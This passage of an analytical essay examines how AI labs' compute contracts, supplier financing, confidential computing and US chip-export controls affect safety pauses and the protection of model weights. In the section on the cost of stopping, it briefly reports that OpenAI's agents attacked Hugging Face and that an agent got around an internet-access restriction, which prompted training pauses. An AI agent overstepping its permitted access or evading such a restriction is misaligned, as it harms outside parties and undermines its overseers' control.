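Banks face a version of the hold-up problem when they pay for chips that suit few users. In October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a $63 billion vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, according to Investing News Network's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion*. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between 72.5 per cent of the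 outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for, up to about $43 billion. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding, 72.5 per cent would be $29 billion. If the equipment then sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the financiers would lose the other $11 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks Google's TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's GPUs, because fewer companies can use them.

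### The SpaceX agreements

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX bind both sides for a much shorter time. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for Nvidia-based capacity, but either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, calculated that the deal committed each side to only about $3.8 billion. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX-Anthropic Deal Has An Expiry Date* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the deal as a 180-day lease followed by 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back.

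By October the two companies had enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion. Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Neither side can cancel during initial periods that end in January and March 2027. After that, either side can give 90 days' notice, so the agreements could end between about April and June 2027. Those 90 days would cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion at the full rate.

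SpaceX could accept a short commitment because it risked less than a company building new data centres. Its first Memphis data centre already existed, and it uses ordinary Nvidia chips that SpaceX can use for its own models or rent to someone else. The risk of hold-up falls more on Anthropic. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports Musk saying that the deal could be renewed at a lower, equal or higher price, or not at all. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but if that capacity arrives late, SpaceX could ask for more in the meantime.

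SpaceX has a lot to lose as well. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. If Anthropic paid $3.1 billion a month and SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same, that share would rise to about half. But during a shortage SpaceX depends on Anthropic less than the share suggests, because it could rent most of the capacity to others. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that in November an account on X claimed the deal would not last beyond mid-2027, and Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back. Neither company confirmed the claim, and a supplier negotiating a renewal would have reason to appear willing to lose the customer.

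The big clouds also depend on a few labs. In May, OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in future revenue that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had under contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone was worth $300 billion. These contracts give a lab less leverage than their size implies, because it cannot threaten to withhold orders it has already signed. A lab would gain leverage if it could not pay, since a cloud might accept a lower rent to avoid an empty data centre.

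### Suppliers as shareholders and lenders

Several suppliers finance the labs that buy from them. Amazon has agreed to give Anthropic up to $15 billion more in $5 billion instalments, each dependent on a capacity milestone. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 per cent and carries no votes or board seat, according to Mint's *Explained*. Google's further funding depends on revenue targets that Anthropic has redacted. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, puts this funding at up to $30 billion, while UA.News, summarising Fortune, gives $20 billion.

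Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, from Anthropic in place of rent on Broadcom's chips. Anthropic cannot draw the money as cash. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues them while it is not meeting certain revenue conditions, and the interest adds to the debt every quarter. Over five years, a $10 billion note would grow to about $15.6 billion at the lower rate and $19 billion at the higher one.

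In a deal announced in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD agreed to give OpenAI up to 160 million AMD shares as it does so, if AMD's share price also reaches certain targets. The shares work like a rebate that grows with each purchase.

A supplier's stake in a lab can lower the price of compute without benefiting the lab's other shareholders. In the worked example of one supplier and one lab, the price without attestation was 115 and each side gained 25. If the supplier owns 12 per cent of the lab, it loses 12 cents as a shareholder for every extra dollar on the price, and the price falls to about 111.6. The lab's gain rises to 28.4, but 3.4 of that belongs to the supplier, so the other shareholders still gain 25.

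A 12 per cent stake in the lab would also not persuade the supplier to provide attestation for free. Attestation costs the supplier 10 and is worth 16 to the lab, and the supplier's share of that 16 would be only 1.9. The supplier would need to own more than 62.5 per cent of the lab to profit.

A supplier that trains competing models may even gain from the lab's difficulties. Suppose a month's delay costs the lab 10 and raises the supplier's profit from its own models by 3. If the supplier owns 12 per cent of the lab, it loses 1.2 on its shares and is still 1.8 better off. Anthropic acknowledges that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It also relies on them for sales, with 48 per cent of its first-half revenue coming through their clouds (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*).

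Debt can give a supplier more leverage than non-voting shares. Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* reports that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due immediately and limit its use of Broadcom's notes to pay them. In the worked example, if a breakdown with the supplier also cost the lab 10 in lost finance, the lab's disagreement payoff would fall from 20 to 10 and the price would rise from 115 to 120.

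The listing should make Anthropic less dependent on its suppliers' money. The company expected to raise about $84.6 billion from the sale of shares and a private placement, although the placement's buyers included Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. Its suppliers will still want it to survive and buy more chips. They have much less reason to want it to slow down, and some of their funding rewards growth.

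### The cost of stopping

Suppose training capacity costs a lab 10 a month, and a month of training is worth 14 to it. The lab finds a safety problem and considers stopping for a month.

| | Pay-per-use | Take-or-pay, capacity idle | Take-or-pay, capacity moved to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training value lost | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Fees saved | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra profit from customers | 0 | 0 | 6 |
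| Cost of the pause | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Under a take-or-pay contract, a lab owes the fees whether or not it uses the compute, so a pause is more expensive than it would be under pay-per-use. But pay-per-use usually costs more per hour, and a lab that pauses may not get the capacity back during a shortage.

The value of moving compute to customers during a pause depends on how many customers are waiting for it. Anthropic benefits from having pooled chips and unmet demand. But it uses most of its compute for training, research and internal work, so moving all of that to customers would more than triple its serving capacity, and it would probably have to cut prices to fill it. Pausing one kind of training should cost much less than pausing all training, because the lab can sell the freed capacity to the customers who value it most.

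At Anthropic's scale, payments of $70.7 billion a year come to about $2.7 billion every two weeks. If two-thirds of that pays for training, research and internal use, halting all of that work for two weeks would leave at most $1.8 billion of capacity idle.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 despite their long contracts. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this type of training, a model practises tasks and learns from scores. The pause followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models, after an agent got around a restriction on internet access. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

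These decisions show that take-or-pay does not prevent a short, partial pause. There seem to be no public figures for what any of them cost or how much capacity either lab moved to other work. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but it attributes the loss mainly to short-term compute and charges for matching donations, so its August pause was probably not a major expense. The pause may still have delayed a model and reduced Anthropic's later revenue.

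A long halt would be much harder to afford. Anthropic has enough cash to cover its commitments for the year to September 2027. But it says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If revenue fell short, Broadcom's notes would become more expensive and Anthropic might not receive all of Google's funding, just as its payments to suppliers were rising.

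Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slower pace across the industry, but thezvi reads the filing as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. If all the labs stopped together, none would fall behind the others, but each would still owe its suppliers money.

### A right to suspend on safety grounds

Anthropic says it may delay training or restrict a release when its safety measures are insufficient, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic prepares for potential $2 trillion IPO valuation*. It could then leave computing capacity unused, but that would not in itself release it from paying. The known ways out of its contracts are a supplier's breach, a default, late delivery, unmet conditions and SpaceX's notice period, and none of these is a right to suspend payment for safety reasons. Such a right could be in the large parts of the published agreements that Anthropic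 redacted. But securities rules allow it to redact only information that is not material to investors, and a right to suspend billions of dollars in payments would probably be material.

SpaceX's 90-day notice is a poor substitute, because a lab that finds a dangerous behaviour needs to stop the same day and may want the capacity back a month later.

A suspension right might cost a supplier little during a shortage. Suppose a lab pays 10 a month and has a 20 per cent chance each year of needing a one-month pause. If the supplier can rent the capacity to someone else for 8, its average cost is 0.4 a year, or a third of 1 per cent of the annual fee of 120. If the capacity stands empty, the cost rises to 2 a year.

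Suppliers would worry that a lab might claim a safety problem whenever its sales were poor. An outside evaluator could decide whether the lab may suspend payments, but the lab would then not know what a pause would cost until the evaluator decided. Lenders would also object if the payments that secure their loans could stop. The lab could instead keep paying during the pause and receive the unused month at the end of the contract. That would protect the lenders, but the lab would need enough cash to pay for capacity it was not using.

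## Terms that protect a lab's own models

Protection against theft should be easier to negotiate than a right to suspend payments, because a lab has an obvious commercial reason to pay for it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on one drive and could be sent over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. A thief with the weights can run the model without having paid to train it and without the lab's safeguards. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors about attacks by states and insiders, including people who might get jobs there under false identities.

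A lab cannot lock its model weights away because it needs them on servers to answer customers and on research machines to develop new models, and suppliers own many of those machines.

### What a lab needs from its suppliers

Encryption protects a model's weights when they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, and someone who controls the server's operating system could then copy them. Confidential computing uses hardware to encrypt or isolate memory while a program is using it, so that even the server's owner cannot read it. Attestation lets the lab check remotely that this protection is on.

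The lab also needs its machines isolated from those of the supplier's other tenants, so that someone who breaks into another tenant's machines cannot reach the lab's. It needs control over who enters the data halls, perhaps with a rule that no technician works on a server alone. Audit rights let the lab check that the supplier follows such rules, and a notice term requires the supplier to tell the lab promptly about an intrusion.

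A badly designed notice term can leave a supplier worse off for reporting a theft. In the worked example with attestation, the supplier gets 58 from the deal and 30 without it. Suppose it discovers a theft that the lab has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting on its own. Staying silent is worth 0.8 × 58 + 0.2 × 30 = 52.4 to the supplier. If the lab would leave on hearing the news, reporting is worth only 30, and the contract would need a concealment penalty of more than 112 to make silence the worse choice. If the lab promises to stay whenever the supplier reports promptly, reporting is worth 58 and no penalty is necessary. If an intrusion could count as the kind of serious breach that lets Anthropic end its big cloud contracts, those suppliers would have a reason to conceal it.

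### One attested job, step by step

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how attestation works on its current chips. A typical job runs as follows.

1. The lab encrypts the weights and copies the encrypted file to the supplier's storage. It keeps the key on a server that it controls.
2. The rented server starts in confidential mode. Its main processor sets aside memory that the supplier's software cannot read. The processor and the GPU each compute fingerprints of what they have loaded.
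3. The lab sends a fresh random number. The processor and the GPU return signed reports containing the fingerprints and that number, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU signs with a key that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory and that no software can read.
4. A verification service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values.
5. If everything matches, the lab's server releases the decryption key into the protected memory. Otherwise the supplier has only a file it cannot read.

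While the model runs, traffic between the processor and the GPUs stays encrypted, as does traffic among the GPUs on systems that support it. The check usually happens once, at the start, so it does not delay individual requests.

Verification reduces the lab's need to trust the cloud provider's technicians, but it makes the lab depend even more on Nvidia, which runs a verification service itself. The lab also needs reliable reference values for Nvidia's chips. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* similarly says that users of such systems still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and outside network operators.

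### What attestation does not prevent

Someone with enough time alone with a server may be able to tamper with the connections between its chips, or extract a signing key and use it to fake a report, so a lab still needs guards and access rules at the data centre. The signed report also does not by itself show where the machine is.

Nvidia acknowledges that its system does not cover software flaws in the application, attacks that make a service unavailable, or networks and storage outside the protected area. The supplier can still switch the machine off. An insider at the lab might also approve a program that secretly copies the weights, and attestation would correctly confirm that the approved program was running.

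A competitor can steal the methods behind a model instead of its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of attacking these methods. Some methods can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and encrypted memory doesn't prevent such leaks.

### What labs have asked for

In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), an early public request to the industry, OpenAI asked for weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU, and for only authorised parties' GPUs to be able to decrypt them. It also asked for isolation between tenants, stricter data-centre security and audits designed for AI. OpenAI conceded that confidential computing for GPUs was immature, that CPU versions had had vulnerabilities, and that success was "far from given".

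Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a longer study that year for RAND, an American research organisation. They identified 38 ways of stealing weights and defined five levels of security, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. They concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, SecurityWeek reported. Some of the necessary measures might take five years, including hardware that could decrypt weights for use without letting the decrypted copy out.

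In 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs listed what a service provider must guarantee to serve models confidentially, including isolated memory, attestation and limits on access by the provider's own staff. That September, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for kill switches in AI clusters, monitoring for abnormal behaviour and secure execution paths in chips, as TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reports. An operator could use a kill switch to stop a misbehaving model as well as to guard against theft.

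### What suppliers sell

elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post from April 2026, dates the extension of confidential computing from ordinary processors to GPUs to 2023. Nvidia's Blackwell generation extended the protection to groups of up to eight GPUs with encrypted links between them. In January 2026 Nvidia announced Vera Rubin racks that protect 72 GPUs together, and called them the first of their kind, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*.

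On 21 October 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal, a version of its confidential computing for frontier developers. The developer rents whole physical servers and runs its own software on them, while the hardware keeps the provider out. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) names Microsoft and Nscale among the clouds that support Nvidia's confidential computing, and both rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic. Google Cloud is adding support for the new version to its A4X Max machines. According to Nvidia, OpenAI already serves ChatGPT partly from machines of that type. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is among the launch customers, and there is no public sign that either uses the feature on those machines.

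Anthropic has a larger gap in protection because TPUs make up about half of its compute commitments and, according to elsiejang1, did not yet support confidential computing in April 2026. The paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs describes a second design, which connects protected memory in an ordinary processor to the accelerator. This would protect the weights until they reached the accelerator, where the lab would need another safeguard.

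elsiejang1 also warns that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or site that holds them, since a thief needs only one copy. This affects bargaining over price too. A lab that moves work between chip families has to secure every family it uses, so a cheaper chip without confidential computing is a less useful alternative than it looks.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing slows models down, and estimates of how much differ widely. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on a server with eight B200 GPUs, changing only whether confidential mode was on. Confidential mode slowed serving by 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. It slowed training by 10 to 13 per cent.

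The difference between the two serving figures comes largely from how the processor sends commands to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In a test with about 181 commands per step, a step took 2.4 times as long when the processor sent them separately, but only 4 per cent longer when it bundled them. Bundling does not reduce the other main source of delay, which is encrypting the results that GPUs exchange. Training involves a lot of these exchanges.

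Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting a small slowdown. Nvidia, which claims up to 98 per cent of normal performance for serving, has the same interest. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a larger slowdown on a single older H100. Speed fell by about 15 per cent for one model and 17.5 per cent for another. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7 and 21.1 per cent of the slower speed, which indicates how much extra capacity a lab would need to make up the loss.

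Neither study tested whether the protection would stop an attacker, and neither measured a training run spread over thousands of GPUs. Traffic between servers could add overhead to such a run.

A lab that rents by the hour bears the loss from any slowdown. Suppose confidential computing would be worth 20 to the lab in the worked example if it did not slow the machines. The capacity is worth 160, so a 2 per cent slowdown in serving costs the lab 3.2 and reduces the term's value to 16.8, still above the supplier's cost of 10. A 12 per cent slowdown in training costs 19.2 and reduces the value to 0.8. The two sides would then agree on the term for serving but not for training. But if the same weights are also on unprotected training machines, a thief can steal them from there, and protecting the serving machines may be worth much less than 20.

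Based on what Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026, a 2 per cent slowdown in serving customers would have wasted about $50 million of capacity, and a 10 per cent slowdown across training, research and internal use would have wasted roughly $600 million.

### Which requests had a known result

| Request | How a lab can check delivery | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs that prove their state and keep weights encrypted | signed reports | Nvidia sells it as a standard feature |
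| No access to weights for the cloud's staff | signed reports, plus audits of the site | Nvidia has sold a version for labs since October 2026 |
| Stricter physical security | visits and audits | none public |
| Audits designed for AI | audit reports | none public |
| Kill switches and monitoring in hardware | tests | none public |

A standard feature may not be available on every machine. Spheron, a small cloud provider, offers confidential mode to customers who reserve capacity but not to those who rent by the hour, because its data-centre partner has to switch the mode on beforehand.

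There seems to be no public example of a lab negotiating a security term for itself. OpenAI came closest in 2025, when it set conditions for hosting its models abroad. It said that nobody would gain access without its direct approval, and that some advanced models might be too risky for certain locations. But this was a statement of policy, and it does not show what any host agreed to.

The lack of examples is only weak evidence that no such terms exist. Unlike a right to suspend payments, a rule about who may enter a server hall is probably not material to investors, so Anthropic could redact it. Labs also have good reason to hide their defences from attackers, and a supplier that has made a concession to one customer may not want its other customers to know.

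Labs almost certainly make private security requests of their hardware suppliers. OpenAI's job notice for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* says the hire will work with partners to align their hardware with OpenAI's trusted-computing and cryptographic requirements. It does not say which partners have agreed to what. OpenAI can also specify these security functions when it designs its own chips.

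### Buyer power or ordinary demand

Suppliers had good reasons to provide confidential computing even without pressure from labs. A lab benefits from it directly, so it can increase the joint surplus of lab and supplier even if the lab doesn't value public safety. thezvi reads Anthropic's listing documents as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, but a company with that attitude would still want to keep competitors from copying its models.

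Many other customers also want confidential computing. Apple will use Nvidia's version on Google Cloud for its AI service, according to Nvidia. Google relies on it to protect Gemini models that run on customers' premises, IT-Online reports. Companies that use AI are also worried about their data. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes a large American utility that cancelled a test of Anthropic's Fable model because Anthropic would not make an irrevocable promise to keep none of the utility's data. The dispute shows that confidentiality affects sales, although confidential computing would not have settled it, because it was about what the lab itself keeps.

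With this wider demand, labs can get a feature that their own payments would not cover. In the earlier example, a chip designer would not spend 14 on a security feature because two separate labs would pay only 5 each for it. If Apple also pays 5, the designer collects 15 and builds the feature. The labs do not have to merge or threaten to leave, and neither pays more than 5.

Delivery is also unusually easy to check. If a supplier secretly left out the protection, it would fail the attestation check and the lab would withhold the key. The lab can therefore pay for the feature without allowing for much cheating. VentureBeat describes this as replacing contractual trust in cloud providers with cryptographic verification. That description is reasonable for the contents of memory, but a lab still has to rely on the provider or an auditor to know who has been in the building.

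Labs' buyer power does not seem to have produced Nvidia's confidential computing feature. The H100 already supported it when OpenAI requested it in 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged that early versions were reaching the market. Nvidia offered protected virtual machines, which suit ordinary businesses, years before it offered protected whole servers to frontier labs. It also kept extending the feature during a shortage, when a lab's threat to buy elsewhere was least likely to influence it.

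Ordinary demand explains this better than buyer power does, though the evidence isn't conclusive. Labs may have made private requests long before 2024, and protecting one GPU is technically easier than protecting a rack, which could also explain why single-GPU protection came first. Confidential Bare Metal matches what labs had asked for so closely that the labs probably influenced its design, but a company can listen to its largest customers because it hopes to sell them more.

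Buyer power is more likely to matter for physical access, audits and notice of incidents. Each data centre has its own staff and layout, so a supplier cannot develop these protections once and sell them everywhere. An audit may also expose other tenants' equipment or the supplier's own failings, and these risks are hard to price. A lab can still offer to pay more for these terms. If the supplier will not change its price or its standard conditions, the lab's best hope is a second provider that has enough spare capacity and is more willing to let inspectors in.

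## Terms that bind a supplier's other customers

A supplier can protect a lab's own servers without losing other business, but it usually loses some when it agrees to terms that bind its other customers. Such terms could exclude buyers in certain countries or developers with poor safety practices. They could also require the supplier to find out who is renting a large cluster, check where its chips are, or sell only chips that report or limit large training runs.

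The United States already imposes some of these conditions by law, and its export rules are the best guide to how they work in practice.

### Checking who rents large clusters

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in Singapore. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, closed much of this gap. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

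A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For Nvidia's H100:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

TechCrunch put the threshold at about 750 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

A supplier cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The supplier must ask whether the data centre has customers from the listed countries, and a refusal to answer is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before shipping. It must also tell the buyer that a later change of use may need a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers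 above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The rule adds up capacity across data centres only if their operators have networked them to work as a whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese developer might therefore rent 700 H100s in each of several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one large model across them but could use them to serve finished models.

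BIS also sorts customers by where they or their parent companies are headquartered, not by how safely they work, so an American developer that refuses all outside testing can rent as much compute as it likes. A lab that wanted its cloud provider to exclude careless developers would need a different check, based on evidence about testing and security. The excluded developer could dispute that evidence much more easily than where its parent company is headquartered.

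### How response time limits a chip's possible location

A supplier that knows who bought a chip may still not know where it is. To find out, a server at a known place can send the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, much as in attestation, and the server times the exchange. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so:

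maximum distance = 300 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) ÷ 2

If the signal takes 10 milliseconds each way, the round trip takes 20 and the chip must be within about 3,000 km. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the true limit is probably closer to 2,000 km. A cautious verifier would still use the larger figure, because part of the route might be a faster radio link.

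The chip's owner can delay the chip's response to a location check, making it look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look closer. The check can therefore prove that a chip is near an approved site, but not that it is in China, because a slow response might be due to a slow network.

The nearest part of China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds cannot be in China. A chip that really is in Singapore should easily respond that fast. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in less than a millisecond to show that it isn't in China. Every extra millisecond the chip spends signing or the message spends in a router adds 150 km to the possible distance, so the verifier needs servers close to the chips and a fast, predictable response. Georgetown University's Center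 for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The method also assumes that the key is still inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small device in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. Without the key, a smuggler can still disconnect the chip, and the supplier then learns that it has gone missing, perhaps months too late to recover it.

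### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require AI clouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for verifying what chips they have and where, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes an open-source program that reads data from each server and sends it to Nvidia but cannot change anything. The tool also uses communication delays to assess location, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

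The tool adds cryptographic proof only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so an operator with older H100s or H200s may find it easier to falsify a report. Nvidia also plans to inspect sites after delivery but has not given a start date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for clouds that fail to comply.

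Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the October quarter came to more than two million GPUs, assuming a GPU with its share of networking equipment sells for about $50,000. The tool therefore covers the equivalent of less than 5 per cent of one quarter's sales.

This requirement works like a term that binds a supplier's other customers, except that it doesn't appear to have come from a customer. Nvidia announced it in the week when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to testify to Congress about chips reaching China. Government pressure explains that timing much better than customer pressure does.

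eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* adds that Nvidia had already limited the share of GPUs that clouds could rent out for Chinese AI development, though it does not give the limit. If the report is right, Nvidia can restrict its customers' customers when it has a reason to.

### Chips that report or limit training runs

Even an accurate location does not show what a chip is doing. Some proposals would have chips count their operations and sign a report, or stop working unless the owner regularly obtains a new licence code. Others would limit how many chips can exchange data at full speed.

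Suppose a government wanted a report of every training run above 10²⁶ operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about a month, while a cluster of 750 would need almost 11 years. A chip's own operation count is not enough to determine which kind of cluster it belongs to. The reporting system would have to identify which chips are working together and distinguish training from serving a popular model, which can also take an enormous number of operations. Location verification requires neither, so it is much closer to practical use.

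Nvidia argued in August 2025 that kill switches and backdoors in chips would give attackers a permanent weakness to exploit. This objection is serious for any control that can disable chips, since a thief with the right key could shut down chips used by hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. It is weaker against a location check, which only reports where a chip is. Advocates of chip controls can also point out that data-centre chips already accept software updates signed by Nvidia, so a thief who stole Nvidia's signing keys could do great damage today.

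Customers' distrust is harder to resolve with engineering. A foreign buyer may worry that Washington will use the same hardware to watch it or cut it off in a political dispute. Days before Nvidia's August statement, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Open-source software lets buyers see what a tool collects, but it cannot assure them that the law will stay the same. OpenAI's head of hardware has asked for kill switches in AI clusters, which suggests that customers object more to someone else controlling the switch than to the switch itself.

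Tracking would also reduce Nvidia's sales. Nvidia earns the same money on a chip whether the buyer keeps it or smuggles it to China, and US prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Supporters of tracking want to stop such sales. Losing honest buyers to Chinese chipmakers would be a real cost, and nobody seems to have published a good estimate of it.

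According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, an industry group that includes Nvidia had also said that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia's decision to require tracking abroad has weakened that claim.

### The bills in Congress

Eastland reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence act. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century but had not yet voted on this one.

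The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or some way of monitoring inventory for exported AI chips, Eastland reports. A designer might be able to meet the second option with inspections and records instead of new hardware. The version a House committee passed would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diverted chips and the department to study further safeguards. That study could revive discussion of controls on training.

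The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also cover remote use of chips in overseas data centres. The Match Act would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over renting chips from abroad. The House passed it in January by 369 votes to 22, according to alimcforever (2026), in *Nvidia, China and the Weaponisation of "National Security"*. The Senate has passed another bill, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting fines, as *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports. A lab that negotiated a sales restriction with Nvidia could offer no comparable protection to an employee who reported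 a breach.

### Anthropic's dispute with Nvidia

Anthropic has campaigned for tighter limits on chip sales to China while relying on Nvidia's chips. In spring 2025 it commented on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan to limit chip exports worldwide. Anthropic asked for stricter thresholds for a middle group of countries, tighter rules against smuggling and more money for enforcement. It described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and packing them with live lobsters. It also argued that American access to more compute was essential for national security.

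Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" (NBC Los Angeles, *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling ‘tall tales'*). It said that China already had half of the world's AI researchers and that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Huang has also argued that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Trump administration announced that May it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally withdrew it in November 2026.

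In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The investment did not stop Anthropic from criticising sales of Nvidia's chips to China. After the US government approved sales of the H200 there in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* notes that the companies had announced the investment only two months earlier.

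The investment also gave Nvidia little reason to adopt Anthropic's view. Anthropic was valued at $183 billion in September 2025, so $10 billion would have bought about 5 per cent of the company at that price, and less at a higher one. If ending sales to China made Anthropic $1 billion more valuable, Nvidia would gain at most about $50 million as a shareholder.

Both companies have money at stake in their arguments, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong. *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, an opinion column in the Business Times, observes that Nvidia would sell more chips if Anthropic had many thriving rivals, while Anthropic has to persuade customers that its models are worth a high price. Chinese labs threaten that price. Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 ranked above most American models in July 2026, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026),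 and Anthropic accuses Moonshot and other Chinese labs of illicitly training on Claude's output.

During a shortage, export limits might also leave more chips for American labs. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied successfully against the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. When asked about the bill at his December hearing, Huang said he did not know its details but agreed that the most advanced chips should go to American companies.

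#### What happened to sales and supply

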